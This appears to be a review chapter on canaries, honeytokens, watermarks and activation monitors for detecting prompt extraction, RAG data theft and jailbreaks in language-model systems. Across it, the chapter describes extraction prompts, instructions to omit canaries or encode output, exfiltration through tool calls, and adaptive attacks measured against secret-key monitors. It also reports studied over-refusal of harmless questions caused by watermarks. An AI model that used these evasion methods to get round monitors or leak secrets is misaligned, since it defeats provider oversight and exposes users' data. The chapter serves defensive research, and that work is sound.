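A 64-bit string has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If a trillion outputs each had one chance to match a given canary by accident, the probability of any match would be 10¹² / (1.8 × 10¹⁹), or about 5 in 100 million. A long reply has more than one chance because a match could begin at any character, but with 1,000 chances per reply, the probability would still be only about 5 in 100,000.

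A longer canary is much less likely to match by chance. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) describes two open-source tools that protect assistants with canaries. Vigil uses 16 hexadecimal digits by default, while Rebuff uses only 8. If each output had one chance to match, a trillion random outputs would contain about 230 accidental matches with an 8-digit canary.

A scanner can also look for near matches, in case the model changes a character. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, first searches for its canary while ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. It then slides a window along the text and scores how similar each window is to the canary. To get the score, it divides the number of edits between the two strings by the length of the longer one and subtracts the result from one. One wrong digit in 16 gives a similarity of 0.94.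 Accepting up to one wrong digit lets 241 strings match instead of one, which raises the chance of an accidental match across a trillion outputs to about 1 in 77,000.

Innocent copying is more likely than chance to cause false alarms. An employee who is allowed to read a whole document may ask the assistant to print it, or an engineer may paste the system prompt into a bug report. A model can also learn a published canary in training. *AgentFairBench* has the same canary in its public repository and its private test questions, so a model that repeats the string may have trained only on the public files. A company can avoid this last problem by keeping its canaries secret and generating a new one for each session, as Vigil does.

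### Leaks that leave the canary behind

A canary works only if the model copies it along with the secret. Gakh and Bahsi collected 11,000 prompts that got an assistant running on GPT-3.5 to reveal its system prompt. The canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff caught almost none of these leaks. Both tools put the canary at the start of the system prompt, and the model repeated its instructions without the canary, perhaps because it didn't treat a random string as part of them. Putting the canary between two sentences instead made little difference.

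The researchers added a line to the system prompt telling the model that the canary was a secret to include only if someone asked for its instructions. Rebuff's check then caught far more of the leaks, about 72%. It caught 41% of those from plain requests and 94% of those from prompts that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and begin its reply with an agreeable phrase.

These rates may be very different for newer models. Only about 2% of the same prompts worked on GPT-4o, and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the experiment shows that a company should test whether its own model repeats the canary before relying on it. The company could also search replies for sentences from the system prompt. This works even if the canary is missing, but an attacker can evade both searches by asking for the text reversed or encoded.

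*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanaryRAG, a system that treats missing canaries as evidence of an attack. It adds several random strings, the canaries, to the retrieved passages and runs the model twice in parallel. The first run answers the user and should never produce a canary. The second wraps the user's message in an instruction to reveal the canaries, and should produce nearly all of them. If the user has told the model to leave out odd strings or write backwards, that instruction tends to disrupt the second run too, and the system detects the attack from the missing canaries.

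CanaryRAG scans the first run as the model writes. It holds back each block of text until it has checked that block together with the next one, in case a canary is split between them. The table shows the share of attacks on a store of medical conversations that CanaryRAG detected.

| Attack | Scanning the reply only | With the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request for the passages | 98.2% | 99.2% |
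| Attacker tells the model to omit canaries | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Attacker tells the model to disguise its output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

In both of the harder attacks, the attacker also put the request for the passages after a harmless first task, to avoid disrupting the second run. The defence nearly doubled the computation, but the two runs happened at the same time and users hardly noticed a delay.

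At most 0.15% of ordinary questions set off a false alarm. That rate is low for a security tool, but it means up to 1,500 false alarms per million questions, far more than the probability of a random match would suggest. That probability doesn't account for cases where the model repeats a canary for no good reason or fails to produce it in the second run.

### Fake passwords and unscanned channels

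Agents often need passwords and access keys to do their work. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) put realistic fakes, called honeytokens, in the text that the agent reads. The tools take the real credentials from a separate store. Suppose an attacker can see m real credentials and k fakes, cannot tell them apart and steals one at random. If the scanner misses a leaked fake with probability β, then:

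probability of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With two real credentials, eight fakes and a miss rate of 1%, the probability is about 79%. It falls to zero if the attacker can identify a real credential from the text, for example from a note that a particular key opens the customer database.

In a test on single messages, scanning the output for fake secrets (honeytokens) caught 30% of attacks and raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary requests. Attackers can also spread a leak over a conversation by extracting one character at a time. In 50 conversations of this kind, honeytokens caught only 6% of the leaks. A monitor that kept a running estimate of how much the agent had revealed caught 90%, although it missed some leaks in which the attacker got what they needed early and then stopped. The 90% is only a rough estimate because the researchers wrote the conversations themselves and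 tested so few.

The prototype scanned the agent's written replies but not the data it passed to its tools. Chauhan and Revankar call this a "severe structural blind spot". If an agent puts a password in a web address and requests the page, the website's owner receives the password, while the user may see only a polite reply about the weather. A longer canary would not help, because the prototype would still not scan the tool calls. The company needs to scan the contents of every tool call before it goes out.

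### Testing another company's system for stolen documents

If someone copies a document store and uses it in a rival service, the owner can no longer scan the output of every conversation, but can still question the rival's system and look for traces of a watermark in the answers. Exact strings are unlikely to appear because the system normally paraphrases the documents.

In *Ward*, Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite 200 documents with a green-list watermark before release. They then asked the suspect system one question about each document and tested all the answers together for the watermark. Each question had to be based on the unwatermarked version, because questions based on the watermarked text greatly increased false positives.

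Each answer can be almost free of the watermark as long as there are enough of them. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and the answers contain N tokens in total, a z-score of 4 requires a green share of:

γ + 4 × √(γ(1 − γ) / N)

With γ = 0.25, 33.7% of the tokens in a single 400-token answer must be green for detection. Across a hundred such answers, only 25.9% must be green, which is less than one percentage point above chance.

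To make the test realistic, the researchers used invented news articles and put several articles about the same events in the store. A correct answer to a question about a fact in the owner's article therefore doesn't prove that the system holds that article, because the fact may have come from another one. In one experiment, a test based on such questions wrongly flagged every system that did not hold the owner's documents.

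Ward made no mistakes in the main experiments, which covered three models, and never needed more than 80 documents. Among systems that held the documents, the highest p-value was about 10⁻⁹. Asking 100 questions cost less than $2 in fees. Ward still worked when software prevented the system from copying any run of ten tokens from its sources, although it then needed 60 questions. The watermark can survive this restriction because it can be detected from much shorter runs.

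A rival who rewrites the documents before using them can still remove the watermark. In *SentinelRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026), paraphrasing one collection with another language model lowered Ward's z-score from 3.40 to −0.44, and translating the text into Chinese and back lowered it to 0.46. The score was already below the threshold of 4 that Ward's inventors used, but a score near zero means that no usable signal was left.

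SentinelRAG therefore hides the mark in the documents' meaning. The owner adds a few documents about things that don't exist, such as a drug called Xylophine-9, and later asks the suspect system what the drug treats. Kwok and colleagues assume that a system without the documents would give the invented answer at most 2% of the time. Under that assumption, getting three correct answers to ten such questions has a p-value of about 0.0009. In the collection where paraphrasing did the most damage, it reduced the number of correct answers from 39 out of 50 to 26, which is still overwhelming evidence that the system used the documents.

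The facts need to be about invented things. An earlier method, RAG-WM, invented connections between real things, and systems without the documents still gave the expected answer up to 29% of the time. RAG-WM could also mislead users, for instance by saying that aspirin treats malaria. Inventing a drug is safer, but Kwok and colleagues did not check that their invented names were unused. A hospital might also reasonably refuse to have fictional drugs in its database.

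Other researchers have extended both ideas. *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) combines distinctive facts with a green-list watermark. For collections of pictures, *Safeguarding Multimodal Knowledge Copyright in the RAG-as-a-Service Environment* (2025) proposes adding images that contain invented acronyms, such as UGP for "Unicorn Grammar Parser", and asking the suspect system what the acronyms stand for.

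### A different copy for each recipient

An identical mark in every copy can show that a document leaked, but not who leaked it. To find the source, investigators have long given each suspect a slightly different version of a secret and waited to see which one appears in the newspapers. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) calls this a barium meal, after the drink that makes the gut visible on an X-ray.

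Suppose a report has ten places where either of two phrases would fit. That allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different copies. If a newspaper prints an extract that includes only four of those places, the extract matches 64 copies, and investigators need other evidence to narrow the list.

Two recipients can also work together by comparing their copies, which will differ in about five of the ten places, and mixing the phrases there at random. They can't see the other five places, where their copies agree, so the mixed version still narrows the suspects to about 32 copies, including both of theirs. *Advances in Security in Computing and Communications* (2017) describes anti-collusion codes, which choose the differences so that a mixed copy can still identify at least one of the people who made it.

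In *Beyond Bit Matching*, Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard (2026) mark each copy of an image with its own direction in a high-dimensional space. When K people average their copies, the signal identifying each person falls to roughly 1/√K of its original strength, so it takes four people to halve it.

A mark that identifies a recipient's copy doesn't prove that the recipient leaked it, because the sender has every recipient's copy too. *Lime* (2014) describes a simple scheme in which the sender embeds both parties' names and the time of the transfer in each document, and warns that a dishonest sender could publish a copy and blame the recipient. Even if the sender is honest, a thief may have taken the copy from the recipient's laptop.

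### Invisible characters

When the wording has to stay the same, as in a contract or a poem, the mark can go in the characters instead. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes lookalike letters, many kinds of space, and characters with no width. A pattern of these can encode a recipient's name.

*Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods Against Large Language Models* (Hellmeier, December 2025) tested whether language models could find such marks. Hellmeier hid the words "Secret Message" in a dummy text using ten methods and gave the marked texts to six models.

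GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified all ten marked texts and the unmarked original. Claude Sonnet 4 missed one, and the other three models did much worse. Reading the hidden message was harder. When Hellmeier told the models which method had produced the mark, none recovered the exact message. Gemini came close twice, with "this is a secret message" and "secret", but these may have been guesses, since other models produced "Hello" and similar phrases. When given the method's source code, GPT-5 and Gemini each recovered the message from about half of the texts.

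The test made one attempt, with one message in one text, on models that are now more than a year old. Hellmeier expects later models to read such marks and recommends encrypting the message first, which would keep the recipient's name private. A leaker could still remove the mark by retyping the text or converting its characters back to ordinary ones.

### Copied words and disclosed meaning

Suppose a manufacturer's assistant can retrieve a memo about closing its Leeds factory in March, and the memo ends with a canary. A supplier who gets the assistant to print the whole memo will probably set off the alarm. A summary will probably leave the canary out, as in the earlier law firm example. A translation might include the canary, because a random string has no translation, but the supplier can ask the assistant to omit it. And if the supplier asks only whether the factory will be open in April,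 the assistant can reveal the closure by answering "no", which doesn't include the canary.

A watermark in the memo's wording cannot show up in a one-word answer. Ward needs many long answers, so it is useful against someone who has taken an entire collection but not against someone who wants only one fact.

Marks based on meaning survive rewording better, but they can be detected only if the marked facts appear in the model's output. *ContextLeak* (2025) tests privacy protections by planting false statements in a model's input, such as that the sun rises in the west, as well as random strings and rare words. A false statement can survive translation, but it won't appear in an answer about an unrelated topic. *SemTrace* (2026) instead uses pairs of facts that the document supports. It encodes a pattern by choosing one fact from each pair, then looks for the chosen facts in text that a model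 writes from the document. The pattern is spread over many facts, so a single fact reveals almost nothing about it.

The company could instead compare the meaning of each reply with its confidential documents. But as Xie and colleagues point out, an answer to an authorised user draws on the same documents and may mean the same thing as a leak. The manager of the Leeds factory and the supplier could ask the same question and get the same reply, but only the reply to the supplier would be a leak. To tell the two cases apart, the software has to check who is asking and what that person is allowed to see.

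CanaryRAG is not designed to solve this problem. In its experiments, a passage counted as stolen only if the output resembled it in both wording and meaning. By that measure, one attack recovered 97% of the passages in the medical store when there was no defence, and 1.6% with CanaryRAG. This is strong evidence that canaries can stop someone from copying a whole document store, but we can't infer much from it about whether the same person could learn a particular patient's diagnosis. Xie and colleagues recommend keeping documents out of retrieval systems altogether if leaking a single fact from them would do serious damage, as with a proprietary chemical process.

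## Marking harmful output to detect jailbreaks

An ordinary output watermark cannot detect a jailbreak because it marks everything the model writes. A cake recipe and a guide to making a weapon carry the same signal. The watermark may help later if the guide turns up on a website, although by then the person who asked for it has had time to use it. The provider can test the text with its key to see whether its own model probably wrote it, then search its records for the conversation.

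Providers want to learn of jailbreaks sooner, because training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop every determined user. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) gives the example of Claude Fable 5. The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to the model three days after its release, following a report of a possible way around its safeguards.

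A conditional watermark, which appears only when the output is harmful, could alert the provider to a jailbreak. It has to depend on the answer and not just the request, since a model that refuses to write a weapon guide is working as intended. Researchers have tried putting the signal in an extra token, the choice of words, invisible characters and the model's internal numbers.

### A token that flags harmful answers

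*A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to produce a special token when its answer is harmful or about to become so. The token is a reserved entry in the vocabulary that ordinary text never uses. The provider's software looks for the token and removes it before the user sees the reply. The method has no secret key, so it depends on the provider controlling everything between the model and the user.

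The training examples include harmful answers with the red flag inserted at a random point, usually near the start. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = a × L_flag + b × D_after + c × D_harmless

L_flag is the sum of −ln(p) over the positions up to the insertion point, where p is the probability the model gives the flag at each position. A probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss and a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7, so training pushes the probability up. D_after and D_harmless are Kullback–Leibler divergences that keep the model's predictions close to the original model's in the text after a flag and in answers to harmless prompts, respectively. Since the loss doesn't train the model to refuse anything, developers can use the method on top of ordinary refusal training.

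The software checks the flag token's probability at every step and raises an alert once it passes a threshold, even if the model hasn't sampled the token. The threshold was 0.001 for two of the models tested and 0.01 for the third. The provider can make the monitor stricter or more lenient by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on 159 harmful prompts. Their method defended almost perfectly against two families of attack, pre-filling and sampling. They counted either a refusal or a flag as a successful defence, so this result covers refusals and flags together. But the models with flags did better than the original models, which could only refuse, so the flag must have caught answers that got past the refusals. It also worked when the harmful request came late in a long harmless conversation, although each training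 example had only one exchange.

Training the flag from the first token of an answer taught the model to base the flag on the prompt, and the flag became more likely in refusals too. To reduce this problem, the researchers left the first few tokens out of the training for two of the models.

They also considered customers who use a provider's fine-tuning service to train the safeguards out of a model. The provider can store the flag training as a separate set of changes to the weights and reapply those changes after the customer finishes. This restored much of the detection, though catching more harmful answers still meant flagging more harmless ones. A simpler version that always put the flag at the start of the answer had done nearly as well in the earlier tests, but it did much worse here.

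### A watermark confined to harmful text

The provider strips out the red flag before the text leaves its service, so nobody can find it in a document later. A watermark in the choice of words would stay in the text. The French fingerprint described earlier shows how to confine a watermark to one kind of text, and a developer could use the same training with harmful text in place of French.

A watermark of this kind reportedly detected 50% of 200-token harmful completions from a jailbroken Llama 3.2 1B at a false-positive rate of 1%, and flagged under 1% of general text. If the scores follow a bell curve, the harmful completions scored about 2.3 standard deviations above chance on average. Doubling the length to 400 tokens would raise that average to 3.3 and the detection rate to about 83%, but short harmful answers would mostly go undetected.

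The French fingerprint was far more reliable. Gloaguen and colleagues detected it in every test, even after retraining the model on French conversations or rewording its replies with software designed to remove green-list watermarks. Their test combines many replies, so a weak signal in each was enough. However, an investigator may have only one harmful document.

Their experiments also suggest that the watermark depends partly on the question. When they instructed the models to answer French questions in English, the English replies still carried a weaker version of the watermark. A watermark trained on harmful text might likewise appear in some refusals, as the red flag did.

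Another advantage of the fingerprint is that outsiders don't know its subject is French. A harmful-text watermark would lack this advantage, because anyone could guess that it covers weapons or malware and weaken the watermark by training the model on unmarked text about those subjects.

### Tagging phishing emails

*Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower kind of harm, phishing emails. A company that plans to release an open-weight model first trains it to put a hidden tag in any phishing email it writes. Mail services can then search incoming messages for the tag, which takes much less computation than having a language model read each one.

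In the simplest version, the phrase "phishing email" in a request triggers the tag, a zero-width space after the word "Dear" or "Subject". A subtler tag changes some words where the model has several good options. The detector finds this tag by comparing how probable the email is under the tagged model and under the original model.

The researchers tried three ways of training Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. When the request contained the trigger phrase, Paladin-base, which is trained only to imitate tagged examples, tagged nearly every phishing email and almost no ordinary ones. The table shows the share of phishing emails each version tagged when the request didn't contain the phrase. The ranges cover four training settings, and the last row gives results for a conventional detector that asks a language model to judge the email.

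| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paladin-base (imitates tagged examples) | 0.4–14% | 0.8–5% | 1–8% |
| Paladin-core (learns to prefer tagged emails) | 44–92% | 82–99% | 35–43% |
| Paladin-pro (earns a reward for tagging) | 29–43% | 37–55% | 30–36% |
| Language model as judge | 81% | 82% | 44% |

Paladin-base had learned to recognise a phrase rather than a kind of email. Paladin-core seems to do very well on Llama 3, but in the test with the trigger phrase, it correctly cleared fewer than 20% of ordinary emails. A model that tags more than 80% of all emails will catch most phishing even if it can't distinguish it from ordinary email. These results don't support the abstract's figure of over 90% accuracy in all scenarios. The conventional detector did as well or better in most cases, but it took five to seven minutes, while searching for the tag took less than a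 second.

The tag is also easy to lose. Software that cleans up invisible characters deletes it, and further training on just 250 untagged phishing emails cut the accuracy of the simplest version by more than 30%. The subtler tags held up better, but the detector caught only about 80% of them and took hundreds of times longer. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that people who know about the tag can easily remove it with further training. Their method therefore depends on criminals not knowing which models add the tag.

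The invisible space involves no key, so anyone can also add it to an honest email to get the message blocked. A company that uses the model to write fake phishing emails for staff training would produce correctly tagged messages without doing anything wrong.

### How activation watermarking works

Aremu and colleagues put the signal inside the model, where users of an online service never see it. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state or activation. One can picture this list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions.

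Harmful and harmless text tend to produce arrows that point in different directions. A provider can therefore train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise harmful answers from the hidden states. But an attacker with the same base model can train a similar probe and search for prompts that get past it. Activation watermarking replaces the direction that anyone could discover with one that the provider picks at random:

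1. The provider uses a secret key to draw a random direction, *w*, for each layer it wants to monitor. The main experiments monitored one layer.
2. It trains the model further on labelled examples, so that hidden states point towards *w* during harmful answers and away from it during harmless ones.
3. It scores a separate set of harmless answers and sets a threshold that only 1% of them exceed.
4. Once the model is in use, it compares the hidden states of each answer with *w* and records an alert if the score is above the threshold.

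The comparison uses cosine similarity. For a hidden state h_t at token t:

c_t = (h_t · w) / (|h_t| |w|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles. With 3,600 dimensions, about as many as Qwen2.5-7B has, their cosine similarity is typically around 1/√3,600, or 0.017. An attacker who guesses a key will therefore almost always get a direction nearly at right angles to the real one.

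The training loss has one form for harmful answers and another for harmless ones:

harmful: loss = sum over t of (KL_t − λ r_t c_t)

harmless: loss = sum over t of (KL_t + λ r_t c_t)

KL_t measures how far the model's prediction of the next token differs from the original model's, so including it in the loss discourages changes in what the model writes. λ (lambda) is the strength of the watermark. The weight r_t rises from 0 to 1 over the answer, because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on. Lowering the loss raises the cosine similarity on harmful answers and reduces it on harmless ones. For harmful answers, the sum starts at the first token that another model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, classified as unsafe, so that training doesn't mark a harmless introduction.

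The detector doesn't know where the harm begins, so it takes a weighted average over the whole answer, with later tokens again counting for more:

T = (v_1 c_1 + … + v_n c_n) / (v_1 + … + v_n), where v_t = t/n

Suppose an answer has four tokens with similarities of −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the weighted average T is 0.425 / 2.5, or 0.17. The plain average is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.15, only the weighted average would trigger an alert.

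The detector needs very little compute because it reuses hidden states the model has already produced, whereas a separate safety classifier has to process the whole answer again. Training the watermark took about four hours on one GPU.

A provider can calculate the false-positive rate of a text watermark because unmarked text has no connection to the key. With an activation watermark, the provider can only measure the rate on sample answers, because the same model produces both the harmless and the harmful answers. If the model treats a harmless answer as harmful, its hidden states will move towards the secret direction, whatever that direction is. A threshold set on everyday conversations might therefore produce many more false alarms for a poison control centre.

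### How many harmful answers it catches

Aremu and colleagues watermarked Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on four attack families. They compared the watermark with two publicly available safety classifiers that read text, LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard, and with a probe, ActProbe. They trained the probe on the same examples and layers as the watermark, so the main difference was the secret direction. The table shows the share of harmful answers each method missed at a 1% false-positive rate.

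| Attack family | LlamaGuard | Qwen3Guard | ActProbe | Activation watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| DeepInception | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Multilingual | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |

The watermark missed the fewest harmful answers in three of the four families, but it still missed between a third and two thirds of them. Its AUC was between 0.90 and 0.96, where guessing would give 0.5. The AUC looks better than the detection rates because it covers every possible threshold. If the scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to detecting about 30% of harmful answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the AutoDAN answers, the watermark had an AUC of 0.90 and caught 32%.

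A false-positive rate of 1% is also high for a popular service. Suppose one answer in 10,000 comes from a successful jailbreak. Among a million answers, the detector would catch between 32 and 66 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. At best, about one alert in 150 would be correct. The provider would need a second, more careful check before acting against anyone.

Tracking accounts over time makes repeated misuse easier to detect. If each miss were independent, a user who obtained five harmful answers with AutoDAN would have only about a 15% chance of avoiding detection on all five. In practice, similar prompts will probably lead to similar misses, so the real figure should be higher. But false alarms also accumulate, and a user with a hundred harmless answers would have a 63% chance of at least one if those were independent too. A provider would therefore have to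 look for accounts with unusually many alerts relative to their usage.

The watermark had a small effect on the model's abilities. Average scores over ten training runs fell by 2.2 percentage points on a programming test, 1.7 on school mathematics, 1.3 on harder mathematics and 1.4 on following instructions. Changes on the other three tests were below one point. Aremu and colleagues point out that benchmarks may miss effects that millions of users would notice. The method also worked on a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and on two models from other families, but these are all much smaller than the models companies most want to protect.

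The watermark occasionally missed harmful material that was only a small part of an otherwise harmless answer, or that the model expressed indirectly, as in a story. In such cases, the average over all tokens may stay below the threshold. A developer could add more stories to the training examples, but would have to label each one as harmful or harmless, which is often hard to decide.

### Attackers who know the method but not the key

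If a classifier is fixed and public, an attacker can run a copy privately, keep only the prompts that evade it, and then use them on the real service. The provider sees none of the failed attempts.

To test whether a secret key prevents this, Aremu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the method and unlimited queries to the monitored model, and let it train any number of substitute detectors. The attacker didn't have the real key and never learned whether the real detector raised an alert. They then changed AutoDAN to favour prompts that got past a substitute detector. The table compares the share of harmful answers missed under the two versions of the attack.

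| Monitor | Original AutoDAN | AutoDAN adapted to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| ActProbe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

The comparison with ActProbe is the best evidence that the key helps. Adapting the attack raised the probe's miss rate from 75% to 93%, because a second probe trained on similar data learns nearly the same direction as the first. Adapting the attack gave no such advantage against the watermark, where prompts chosen to evade one key evaded a different key 37% of the time on average, with a range of 24% to 59%.

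Aremu and colleagues conclude that the watermark more than halves evasion by adaptive attackers, who evaded it 37% of the time, compared with 79% for the next-best monitor. But an attacker who knows the method can still use the original AutoDAN, which evaded the watermark 68% of the time. The secrecy of the key explains why adapting the attack didn't help, but not why it made the attack so much less effective. If the attacker uses the more effective version against each monitor, the watermark misses 68% of attacks, compared with 88% for Qwen3Guard, 90% for LlamaGuard and 93% for the probe. The watermark still does better than the other monitors, but by much less than in the comparison of adaptive attacks.

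Using several substitute keys at once gave the attacker no clear benefit. Of 1,000 prompts, 16 led to harmful answers that evaded four substitute detectors, and 6 of those 16 also evaded a fifth. That is again about 37%, but with only 16 prompts the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%.

In another test, the researchers prepared the attacks on a watermarked Mistral-7B and then used them on Qwen2.5-7B. Without a monitor, 12% to 32% of the prompts produced harmful answers, depending on the attack family. With the watermark, 0.2% to 13% produced harmful answers that the detector missed. Some of that drop may have come from the extra training rather than the detector, because the unmonitored comparison used the original model.

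All these results assume that the attacker gets no feedback from the real detector, as when a provider silently records alerts and reviews them later. If the service blocked every flagged answer or suspended accounts immediately, an attacker could use the service's reactions to learn about the secret direction. Aremu and colleagues did not test their method against such an attacker.

### Identifying which secret the model revealed

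A provider can also use several secret directions in the same model, one for each kind of violation. Random directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so moving a hidden state along one should barely change its component along the others. The detector calculates a score for each direction and picks the highest.

Aremu and colleagues tried this with 20 invented people. They trained a model to memorise a short biography of each person, including a password-like secret, and assigned each person a separate direction. Whenever an answer revealed a person's details, training pushed the hidden states towards that person's direction. They then used 100 different prompts to ask for each person's details, including some designed to avoid detection.

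When the model revealed someone's information, the detector identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A separate test measured how well each person's detector could distinguish disclosures from other text. On average, the detectors caught 80% of disclosures at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, according to the detailed results, though the introduction gives the rate as 0.1%. With 11,900 negative examples, a rate of 0.01% is about one false alarm, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

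This experiment is as relevant to data leakage as to jailbreaks. An ordinary canary, a planted string, reveals a leak only if the model copies it into the output, but the hidden states might reveal a leak even if the output omits the string. The test covered facts the model had memorised in training, so a company that wanted to protect documents its assistant retrieves while running would have to show that the method also works for those.

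The abstract describes the 20 people as "20 monitored policies", which makes the result sound more general than it is. Each invented person has a different name and secret, but real policies overlap much more. A single answer might break the rules on fraud, phishing and impersonation at once, and picking the highest score would identify only one of them.

### What a secret key adds to a safety classifier

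A key makes a monitor harder to copy, but it doesn't make the monitor better at distinguishing harmful output from harmless output. The activation watermark was trained on labelled examples, and Qwen3Guard-Stream marked where the harmful part of each answer began. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels would learn the same mistakes. In the tests, a language model from OpenAI judged which answers were harmful, with instructions to count usable, specific help and to exclude warnings, general education and vague answers.

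Suppose the people who labelled the examples marked every discussion of drug doses as harmful. A public classifier and a secret watermark based on those labels would both flag a nurse's question about a safe dose. The nurse's employer could test the classifier, find the pattern and complain about it, but only the provider could easily find the pattern in the watermark. Aremu and colleagues warn that hidden detectors could enforce rules that users would want to contest, and Xhonneux and colleagues note that their red flag could be used for censorship as well as safety.

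A provider can also get some of the benefit of a secret key by keeping an ordinary classifier private, so that attackers can't run an exact copy of it. But the results for ActProbe suggest that this protection is limited when the underlying model is public, because an independently trained probe was a good enough substitute. The secret key should therefore help most when a company offers an online service based on an open-weight model.

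Neither kind of monitor works once users run the model on their own computers. They can leave out a separate classifier, and no one else sees the hidden states that an activation watermark depends on. They can also ignore a red flag, because the harmful answer is just as useful with the flag in it. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore say their method does not apply when users have the weights. Someone who checks the text could still detect a mark in it, but users with the weights can remove the mark by training the model further, as Paladin's results show.

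### How output watermarks affect refusals

An output watermark can change how often a model refuses, even if the watermark has nothing to do with safety. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested this with the green list and Gumbel sampling on four models, using harmful questions and harmless ones that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

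The effect differed between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave more unsafe answers with a watermark, while their refusals of harmless questions barely changed. Qwen2-7B's refusals of harmless questions fell by 7.0% under the green list and 9.1% under Gumbel sampling, but its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but its refusals of harmless questions rose by 14.2% and 43.5%.

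The green list could have this effect because its words are chosen regardless of meaning. The model becomes less likely to refuse if the words that usually begin a refusal happen to be off the list, and may refuse too much if they are on it. The first few words matter most, since a model that has started to answer tends to carry on.

The results for Gumbel sampling are more surprising because it is distortion-free, so the chance of a refusal, averaged over all keys, should be the same as without a watermark. Verma and colleagues suggest that restricting the randomness changes the answers the model gives. The chat format may also contribute. If every prompt ends with the same few tokens that open the model's turn, and the watermark computes its random numbers from those tokens, the first word of every reply depends on the same random numbers. A single key could then make "Sorry" a more likely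 opening across thousands of conversations. A provider could check for this by measuring refusals under several keys before choosing one.

Verma and colleagues propose a simple remedy. The model writes two to four watermarked answers to each prompt, a separate model scores them for helpfulness and safety, and the user gets the best one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected improvement over an unwatermarked answer is at least:

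C × √(ln n) − ε

Here n is the number of answers, ε (epsilon) is the damage from the watermark and C is a constant that depends on how much the scores vary. The benefit grows very slowly with n. Sixteen answers give only twice the gain of two, because ln 16 is four times ln 2.

In the experiments, choosing the best of two to four answers was enough to bring safety and truthfulness back to about their original levels or better, and it also reduced refusals of harmless questions. Choosing the best of two hardly affected watermark detection. For Llama, the detector missed 6.4% of green-list texts with this selection and 6.5% without it, and 3.3% of Gumbel texts with it and 2.5% without it.

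This remedy compensates for the damage without removing it. Picking the best of four answers would improve an unwatermarked model too, and the provider has to pay for all four. Plain Gumbel sampling gives the same answer every time, so the researchers had to add some randomness, and their version is no longer distortion-free. Newer schemes such as textGrain and Keyrings already produce varied answers, and a provider could choose among those answers without changing the watermark.

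### Do watermarks really make jailbreaks easier?

If a watermark weakens refusals, it might also help jailbreaks succeed. *Measuring Watermarking under Jailbreaking* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested six watermarking methods on four models, using two sets of harmful requests and three attack settings. Most researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that an automatic judge counts as successful. Watermarks often raised this rate, especially those that change the model's probabilities, such as the green list.

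But the models often gave no more real help with the harmful requests. Han and colleagues also had people judge the answers and scored them with StrongREJECT, a test of how fully an answer complies with a harmful request. Neither measure rose in line with the attack success rate. The watermark had changed the wording in ways that misled the automatic judge.

A small change in the judge's errors can produce a large change in the result. If a share p of answers is truly harmful, and the judge recognises a share s of these but wrongly counts a share f of the harmless ones, then:

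measured success rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 10% of answers are harmful and the judge correctly flags 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless answers, the measured jailbreak success rate is 18%. If the watermark makes the wording odd enough to raise that error rate to 20%, the measured success rate rises to 27%, although still only 10% of the answers are harmful.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses another likely case of this problem. Earlier researchers had found that attack success rates fall as answers get longer. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, so the judge probably makes different errors on long answers than on short ones. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting separately how fully the model complied, how severe the harm would be and what resources the attack required, because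 a single success rate combines them.

These findings weaken the evidence that output watermarks make models more dangerous, but largely do not affect the evidence that they cause excessive refusals. A refusal is much easier to recognise than a harmful answer, and a 43.5% increase in refusals of harmless questions is too large to be explained by a few odd phrases. The findings also bear on the activation watermark's results, because its tests relied on an automatic judge to decide which answers were harmful. If that judge counted some harmless answers as harmful, the 34% to 68% miss rate includes answers that the detector was right not to flag.

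## Which models mark their text, and who can check

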